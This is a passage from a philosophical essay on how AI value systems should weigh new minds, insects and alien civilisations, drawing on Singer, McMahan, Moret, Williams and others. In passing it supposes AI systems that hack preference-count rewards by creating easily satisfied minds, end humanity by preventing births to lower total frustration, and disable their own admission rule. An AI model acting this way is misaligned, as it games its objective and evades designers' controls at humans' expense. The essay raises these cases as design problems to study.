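Singer also tried to solve the problem by changing how satisfied preferences count. *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (McMahan, 2025) traces this change to a challenge from the legal philosopher Herbert Hart. Singer had argued that killing a person is worse than killing an animal with no sense of its own future, because the person wants to go on living. Hart replied that if other people's preferences can outweigh this wish, then new preferences created for the purpose should be able to outweigh it too. An AI rewarded for the total number of satisfied preferences could hack its reward in this way, by creating beings whose preferences are easy to satisfy.

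Singer answered with what he calls the debit view of preferences. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the preference only cancels it. He observes that we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. Creating a thousand minds and granting their thousand wishes therefore leaves the balance unchanged, while the humans' debits rise from 5 to 9.

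Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends the same idea under the name "antifrustrationism". He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is as good as not having the preference, so "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*). Of the rules in the table, only this one rejects creation in both cases. It also removes the AI's incentive completely, because the AI can't improve its score by creating satisfied minds, however many it creates.

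The drawback of minimising total frustration is that an empty world gets a perfect score. Ten half-satisfied humans have a total frustration of 5, while a world without humans has a total of 0. The AI would have to count people's wish to go on living, so it might not kill anyone, but it could stop them having children. Even if this left all ten humans completely frustrated, the total would be 10. If they stayed half satisfied and had eleven half-satisfied descendants, the total would be 10.5. The AI would therefore end humanity by preventing those births, because that gives the lower total.

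The AI might also remove people's wishes instead of granting them. If a satisfied preference is no better than an absent one, removing someone's desire to write a novel is as good as helping them write it. People could object that they want to keep their ambitions, and the AI would have to count that preference unless it removed it too.

McMahan thinks the debit view is wrong even about ordinary lives. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, which matter only if we are going to stay alive, and categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive. Thirst is usually conditional, so it suits Singer's argument, but wanting to raise a child or finish a book is categorical. We are born without categorical desires. If the debit view were right, satisfying the ones we develop would only return us to zero, so preferences could never make a life good,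 and because everyone also has some frustrated desires, no life would be worth living.

Singer replies that lives also contain things that are good whether or not anyone wants them, such as happiness, friendship and knowledge. McMahan argues that this reopens the original problem. If the happiness in a new life can outweigh that person's own frustrated desires, enough happiness in new lives should outweigh an existing person's desire to live. Singer could say that no amount of happiness outweighs a frustrated preference, but then it would be wrong to have children, since every child will have some frustrated preferences.

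An AI designer would face the same choice. An AI that only minimises frustration would prefer an empty world, because nobody there could be frustrated. Suppose it also gets a small bonus for each happy mind that exists. In the first case, creating the new minds raises the humans' frustration by 4, so a bonus of just over 0.004 per mind would make creating them worthwhile.

Each rule has a serious drawback, which is unsurprising given a theorem Eckersley describes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of possible populations implies at least one of six conclusions that most people find unacceptable. One is that a vast, drab population like Parfit's Z can be better than a very happy one. Another is that it can be better to add a few tortured people than many people with good lives. Eckersley adds that having the AI learn its ranking from human choices doesn't avoid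 the theorem, since the result is still a complete ranking.

Eckersley suggests that AI systems should treat some outcomes as impossible to rank against each other. An AI might then be unable to judge whether a thousand satisfied minds make up for ten impoverished humans. He admits that it is unclear what the AI should do next. Its options include doing nothing, asking for human supervision and choosing at random. Doing nothing or asking would protect the humans in the first case, but choosing at random would create the minds half the time.

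### Moret's admission rule

Moret's own solution leaves the choice to the beings who already exist. At each moment, the AI does what would best fulfil the extrapolated volitions of all sentient beings who then exist. If its action creates new beings, they join the extrapolation base, and the AI considers them in its next decision.

Under this rule, the AI gets no credit for satisfying minds that don't exist when it decides. In the first case, it consults only the ten humans, who would lose if the thousand minds were created. Moret adds that the humans' extrapolated selves would understand that, under the rule, anyone they created would later help steer the AI, so they would avoid creating a population that could take it over.

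The rule resembles the prior-existence view, but it gives the future more weight because existing beings can care about their descendants. If existing beings want a stable climate in 2200, the AI will work for one. Future beings' own preferences also count once they exist, which they would not under ordinary CEV.

Until they exist, future beings depend entirely on the goodwill of others, and Moret objects to animals being in that position. Eckersley worries that methods which pool the preferences of existing agents could lead to a "dictatorship of the present". Moret's rule avoids this for harms that the AI can still stop once the victims exist, such as suffering in a simulation. It can't help people born after someone has used up a resource they needed.

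Timing also matters for minds that run fast. If the AI updated its base once a day, minds running a thousand times faster than humans could suffer for 2.7 subjective years before their preferences counted. If someone deleted them before the update, their preferences would never count. Moret has the AI update after every action, so the delay depends on how long a single action can last.

The AI would also have a reason to disable the rule. If it works only for those who exist today, it will do worse by their standards once newcomers change its aims. It could serve today's beings better by creating useful minds and then refusing to count their preferences. The designers would therefore have to build the updates so that neither the AI nor the beings it serves could switch them off.

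Moret says the preferences of those already in the base would entirely determine which beings come into existence. This is true only of beings the AI creates. His rule includes everyone who exists, so Dr. Evil's copies would join the base as soon as he ran them, unless the AI had prevented him from making them.

### Admitting allies

The existing beings might themselves want to create minds for their votes. Suppose 100 beings have votes, 51 of them support one side of a lasting dispute, and the AI settles every question by majority rule. The minority needs to win over only two of the others to prevail. The majority then has the AI create 101 new minds that share its view, which gives it 152 of 201 votes, or about 76%. Even if all 51 original supporters later joined the minority, the newcomers would outvote the original beings by 101 to 100.

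Moret expects extrapolated beings to foresee the effects of new admissions, but here that same foresight makes the plan attractive. It would also make the majority cautious, because the newcomers could later admit others whom the original 51 would never have chosen. The majority would therefore be safest choosing allies whose views could not change.

Moret doesn't propose majority rule, and other aggregation rules make this harder. With a weighted sum, the 49 could block the admission if they stood to lose more than the 51 stood to gain. Yudkowsky's version of CEV counts opposition more heavily than support, so 49 determined opponents could probably block it. But any group that can block the creation of hostile voters can also block the creation of anyone else. If admission required unanimous consent, a single objector could prevent all new lives that needed the AI's help.

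A two-thirds requirement would stop a group of 51, but a group of 67 could still admit enough allies to keep its two-thirds permanently. Designers could instead let only the original 100 vote on admissions. This would prevent newcomers from entrenching a majority but leave them without a say in one of the most important decisions the AI makes, however many generations passed.

### Whether full standing and safe incentives can coexist

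Moret's rule removes the AI's own incentive and leaves everyone else's. The remaining question is whether any rule can give newcomers full standing once they exist and still give nobody a reason to create them for their votes. Three conditions are enough to make this impossible:

1. Each newcomer has as much say as anyone else.
2. Extra support for an outcome can change the result.
3. Someone can create supporters of an outcome for less than the outcome is worth to them.

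If all three conditions hold, someone will sometimes gain by creating voters. Discounting the votes of copies gives up the first, and Conitzer's voting rules nearly give up the second. Quotas, bonds and monitoring are meant to prevent the third.

An AI that controlled the creation of all new minds could also undermine the third condition by matching the newcomers' views to those of the existing population. If 51% of existing beings supported one side, 51% of the new minds would too. The new minds could have full votes, and nobody would gain by asking for more of them, because the proportions would stay the same. The new minds could change their views later, as children do.

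Matching would work for disputes unrelated to what kind of beings the voters are, but it would fail when newcomers shared interests that few existing beings had. A thousand digital minds would probably all want cheap electricity and protection from deletion, whatever their mix of political views. An AI could design them not to care about being deleted, but it would then be engineering their consent to being treated worse than others.

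To settle the question, researchers could look for a rule that works even when newcomers share interests of this kind, or try to prove that none exists. They would also need to know whether an AI could control the creation of newcomers without monitoring every computer that could run a mind. If it could, newcomers could have full votes under a quota, and the only losers would be beings that were never created. Otherwise, designers would have to choose between giving newcomers less say and accepting that people will create them for their votes.

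## What of vast populations that nobody manufactured?

Designers don't face that choice with insects, which existed long before AI, or with any civilisations on other planets. Nobody created these populations to win a count. A quota on new minds would not reduce their numbers, they have no maker to punish, and there is no original voter whose single vote they could share. Someone who objects to Dr. Evil's trillion copies only because he made them to gain power has no such reason to object to counting the preferences of ten quintillion insects, so anyone who still objects must think the numbers themselves are the problem.

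A guaranteed share would still limit what humans could lose, but it is less attractive with insects than with digital minds. The 0.01% that humans get under Shulman and Bostrom's policy C could be plenty in a world that digital minds had made rich. Insects would contribute very little wealth, though the AI might create a great deal by itself. If an AI divided today's land this way, humans would get about 15,000 square kilometres, a little more than the area of Montenegro.

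### Counting insects

The Smithsonian Institution quotes an estimate of about ten quintillion (10^19) living insects, or 1.2 billion for every human. The estimate is rough, but ants alone would be enough to swamp human interests. Biologists think there are about 20 quadrillion of them, so if each ant and each human had equal weight, humans would have 0.00004% of the total.

Most people who would include insects would also give them less weight, because insects may feel nothing, or much less than we do. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a human has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. The table treats every insect as a fruit fly and uses the number of neurons as a crude measure of capacity to feel.

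| Weight of each insect | Insects' total weight, in human equivalents | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a human | 10 quintillion | 0.00000008% |
| Discounted for a 10% chance of sentience | 1 quintillion | 0.0000008% |
| In proportion to neurons | 16 trillion | 0.05% |
| Neurons, and a 10% chance of sentience | 1.6 trillion | 0.5% |
| Neurons, and a 1% chance of sentience | 160 billion | 5% |
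| In proportion to the square of neurons | 27 million | 99.7% |

Humans regain a majority only if the combined discount on insects is greater than a factor of 1.2 billion. Doubt about sentience alone can't plausibly supply that, because we would have to put the chance that insects feel anything below one in a billion. A discount for capacity could be large enough. If an individual's weight is proportional to its number of neurons raised to some power, humans and insects have equal total weight when the power is about 1.57. The human share goes from almost nothing at a power of 1 to almost everything at a power of 2, and nobody knows which power is right, or whether neurons are the right thing to measure.

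Ten quintillion insects at full weight could outvote humanity, because insects of the same species have very similar minds and their preferences would probably lean the same way. If each insect instead chose at random, as if by coin toss, the typical margin among them would be only about three billion, and 8.3 billion united humans would nearly always prevail.

### What extrapolated animals would want

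Adding animals changes the result only if they want something different from what humans want for them. One example is Arbital's animal God-Emperors. Moret considers another, that predators might want to go on killing. The AI he describes would build a model of each animal's mind and enhance that model, not the animal itself, by giving it more knowledge and more time to think. It would then act on what the models agreed on.

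Moret replies, as he does about astronomical suffering, that the victims' own wishes would prevent it. He thinks a tiny risk would remain, but that it would be unreasonable to reject the proposal for failing to rule out every disaster.

His reply is convincing when victims outnumber those who harm them. A ladybird can eat thousands of aphids in its life, so aphids that didn't want to be eaten would easily outvote ladybirds. It is much less convincing when the victims are few, as humans would be.

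The reply also has a consequence many people would dislike. If the wishes of prey outweigh those of predators, the AI should presumably end predation, along with parasitism and starvation. Moret thinks suffering may predominate in most wild animals' lives, so the AI might remake nearly every ecosystem, and people who love wild nature would have almost no say.

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams discusses this idea of policing nature. Utilitarians usually answer that people have better uses for their time and energy. Williams finds this unconvincing and suspects that it hides a more basic reaction, that there is "something altogether crazy about the idea". A superintelligent AI would have time and energy to spare, so the usual answer would not apply to it.

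### Civilisations elsewhere

An AI could go much further and include every sapient being it believes exists anywhere, perhaps in an infinite multiverse. If the multiverse were infinite, the human share would have no definite value until the designers chose how to compare infinite populations. The AI would also be relying on guesses about minds it had never observed.

Arbital gives three reasons against including such populations. One is that large numbers of these beings might have volitions as alien as those of an ichneumonid wasp, whose larvae typically feed on a living host. The other two resemble its reasons for leaving out mammals: extrapolated humans can include these beings later, and the beings aren't here to protest.

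The reason about wasps would apply equally well to an alien designer deciding whether to include us. If the decision were left to extrapolated humans, the strangers would depend on human goodwill, as animals do. The strangers' absence is the weakest reason, because it stops being true once they arrive.

Moret draws the boundary differently. Sentientist CEV covers all "affectable" beings, so it excludes a civilisation that the AI could never influence. But if outsiders join the base once the AI can affect them, the beings already in it have an odd incentive to keep the AI away from outsiders, even when the outsiders need help.

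In his 2024 paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom argues that remote civilisations may matter before any contact. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings' preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale, which might be alien superintelligences or, if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it. He thinks we may have moral and prudential reasons to build an AI that respects the host's norms, and that it could be arrogant to insist that human norms prevail everywhere. The host matters partly because of its power, so this isn't an argument for giving larger populations more weight. It also gives AI designers little guidance, because nobody knows what the host's norms are. An AI that guessed wrongly could sacrifice human interests for beings who didn't want that.

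### Meeting a larger civilisation

If our AI meets a quadrillion strangers who have their own AI, it could include their preferences in its total, bargain with them, or keep serving humans while treating the strangers with respect.

If only our AI widened its base to include the strangers, they would hold over 99.999% of the weight. Their AI would work only for them and ours would work almost entirely for them, leaving humans with nearly nothing. If both AIs widened their bases, they would share one aim and have no reason to fight, though humans would still have almost no weight. Our AI should therefore not widen its base without good evidence that theirs will do the same.

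Bargaining protects humans only while the strangers have something to gain from our cooperation.

The remaining option resembles the non-aggression pact that Williams considers for species too different to live together. Each AI would serve its own population and leave the other alone. This protects the smaller side without giving it power over the larger, but someone still has to decide who owns what. If humans had claimed the whole Milky Way before the strangers arrived, respecting that boundary would look more like hoarding than fairness, because each of us would have at least twelve stars while a quadrillion strangers might share one.

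A defender of equal counting can point out that the rule isn't biased against humans. Suppose one civilisation has 99 billion members, another has one billion, and only one of them can get what it wants. Under the rule, the smaller civilisation yields, whether or not it is human. If we expect the other civilisation to yield when we are the 99 billion, we can hardly refuse when the numbers are reversed.

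This symmetry shows that the rule is consistent, but people can accept the symmetry and still reject the rule. Someone who might turn out to be any of the 100 billion individuals has a 99% chance of belonging to the larger civilisation, and would probably choose majority rule. But for a whole civilisation that didn't know whether it was the larger or the smaller, majority rule would offer the same even chance of winning as a coin toss. If losing its home would be much worse than gaining another would be good, it would do better to agree that each side keeps its own. The symmetry therefore supports yielding to numbers only if the parties to the agreement are individuals rather than civilisations.

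Other rules are symmetrical too. Each civilisation could favour its own members, but then a more powerful one could permissibly leave us with nothing. Each could be guaranteed 0.01% of everything, but ten thousand such guarantees would leave nothing for any other civilisation.

Deferring to larger populations also rewards growth, because a civilisation that expected to meet others would have a reason to multiply first. Those others might be unable to tell that it had done so, and natural and manufactured populations would then be no easier to distinguish among civilisations than among digital minds.

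### Majorities that wish humans harm

A large population might want to harm humans. If a quadrillion strangers each mildly wanted humanity to suffer, each human would have to care over 120,000 times as much as each stranger to outweigh them when preferences are simply added up. Designers could exclude such wishes from the sum.

They could apply Arbital's fallback for selfish human majorities, which leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others. Arbital presents this as a kind of poetic justice, because if it is acceptable to act without regard for others, those who do so can't complain when others exclude them without regard for their wishes.

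Excluding hostile wishes would work against sadists, but it removes only the worst form of the problem, because the strangers might have nothing against us. Suppose each of them would gain 1 unit of satisfaction if the AI turned the Solar System into computers, while each human would lose 100,000. The strangers would gain 1,000 trillion units in total and humans would lose 830 trillion, so the sum favours the computers. The strangers want the computers, not our deaths, and they may care about us and regret the loss, so the exclusion would not cover their preference.

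Limited aggregation would do better here, because a gain of 1 is too small to count against a loss of 100,000. It would probably also stop insects from outweighing a human life. But it would not protect humans from strangers who needed the Solar System to survive, just as it would not protect them from digital minds facing deletion.

Strangers who studied factory farming might conclude that many humans would fail a test for selfishness. To apply the test to them fairly, we would also need to accept their verdict on us.

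### Whether loyalty to humanity is a reason

Williams thinks a human can properly side with humanity. He thinks nothing is important to the universe, but humans are more important to us, and he sees no mistake in acting on that. He calls insects "truly wonderful", but thinks we can use insecticides without having to show that it is better, from some neutral standpoint, for humans to flourish at their expense.

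Peter Singer considers favouring one's own species a prejudice like racism. Williams thinks people defend the two attitudes differently. Racists who had to justify themselves usually claimed that other races were less intelligent or less moral, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. He grants that this doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. He also argues that it is already prejudiced to ask only how "we" should treat women or people of another race, because those people can speak for themselves. He thinks how we should treat animals is the only question there could be in their case.

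Intelligent aliens would raise questions besides their numbers. Williams imagines visitors who are benevolent, reasonable and better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much cultural independence leads to instability, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to a people defending its culture, and says they appeal to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already have. He then supposes that the visitors conclude, fair-mindedly, that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. A collaborator who refused to accept that could not be sure of having a better motive than prejudice. Williams ends by asking readers which side they are on.

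Singer replies that people ask this question to demand loyalty to a tribe, and that we should side with whoever is doing what is right. According to a 2010 review in The New York Review of Books, he thinks ethics requires us to take a standpoint that transcends our society and our species. His method, which comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, is to judge an action by asking what we would want if we were in the position of each being affected, and weighing those preferences by their strength. If a quadrillion strangers were affected, they would occupy nearly all of those positions.

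Williams objects that nobody could take on the suffering of every creature. It would be "an unendurable nightmare", and someone who felt it would want to destroy the planet. Singer answers that an ideal observer would also feel the world's pleasures, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect such an observer to want annihilation. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams, arguing that the pleasures would hardly console anyone who felt all that pain. This is a fair objection to using the observer as a model for a person. But an AI need not feel preferences to add them up, so the objection gives more reason to doubt that people should live by the AI's total than to distrust the total itself.

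Singer is also closer to Williams than their examples suggest, because he is drawn to the view that reasons depend on what we care about and accepts that someone who declines to make a great moral sacrifice isn't irrational. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, another critic of Williams, thinks humans could justifiably resist aliens who tried to kill them for the sake of a better world, because self-interest can be a separate source of reasons. Someone could therefore hold that morality favours the strangers but that humans may still refuse to give way. An AI has no life of its own to defend, so its designer faces a difficult choice between having it do what is morally best and having it act as an advocate for humans.

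Even if loyalty is a good reason to favor humans, that doesn't settle how much more they should count. Grau says only that being human can count morally, and leaves open when and how much. In a plain sum, each human's interests would have to be multiplied by about 120,000 to match a quadrillion strangers, and by 1.2 billion to match insects at full weight. Few people think loyalty to their own country justifies multipliers anywhere near that large. Loyalty is easier to defend as a reason to keep control of one's own home than as a reason to count strangers for almost nothing.

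Some defences of favouring humans would justify putting our interests ahead of insects' but not ahead of intelligent aliens'. *Slandering Speciesism* argues that we are bound to other humans because they are our own kind. But it adds that we would have to recognise all members of another species as moral equals if some of them could make agreements with us and claims on us. Intelligent aliens probably could, though no non-human animal on Earth can. Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argues that Singer fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice, and that most of us aren't really speciesists. He thinks we accept "modal personism", which gives special weight to beings who are persons or could have been. That weight would go to intelligent aliens as well as humans, but not to insects.

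In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), Singer argues for replacing the idea that all human lives have equal value with a graduated scale that covers both humans and animals. Such a scale could justify giving insects much less weight than humans, but it would not protect humans from being outweighed by aliens whose mental capacities exceeded ours.

### What would settle the question

For insects, the most useful evidence would show whether they feel anything and how the capacity for feeling grows with the size and structure of a brain. Designers would also need to know whether an extrapolated animal's wishes come from the animal. Several teams could extrapolate the same squirrel's wishes by different methods and compare the results. Agreement would be some evidence that the squirrel's own mind determined the answer. If the results differed, the designers would be choosing its wishes for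 it, and including ten quintillion insects would give nearly all the weight to whoever wrote the method.

Evidence that no other civilisation exists within reach would remove the practical problem. Without it, people could choose a rule before learning which side was larger, and check whether they would accept it from either position. They would have to decide whether the rule applies between individuals or between whole civilisations, and discoveries about aliens are unlikely to settle that. An AI that met another civilisation would also need a way to verify that the civilisation followed the same rule, because yielding to a larger population is fair only if that population would have yielded to us had we been larger.
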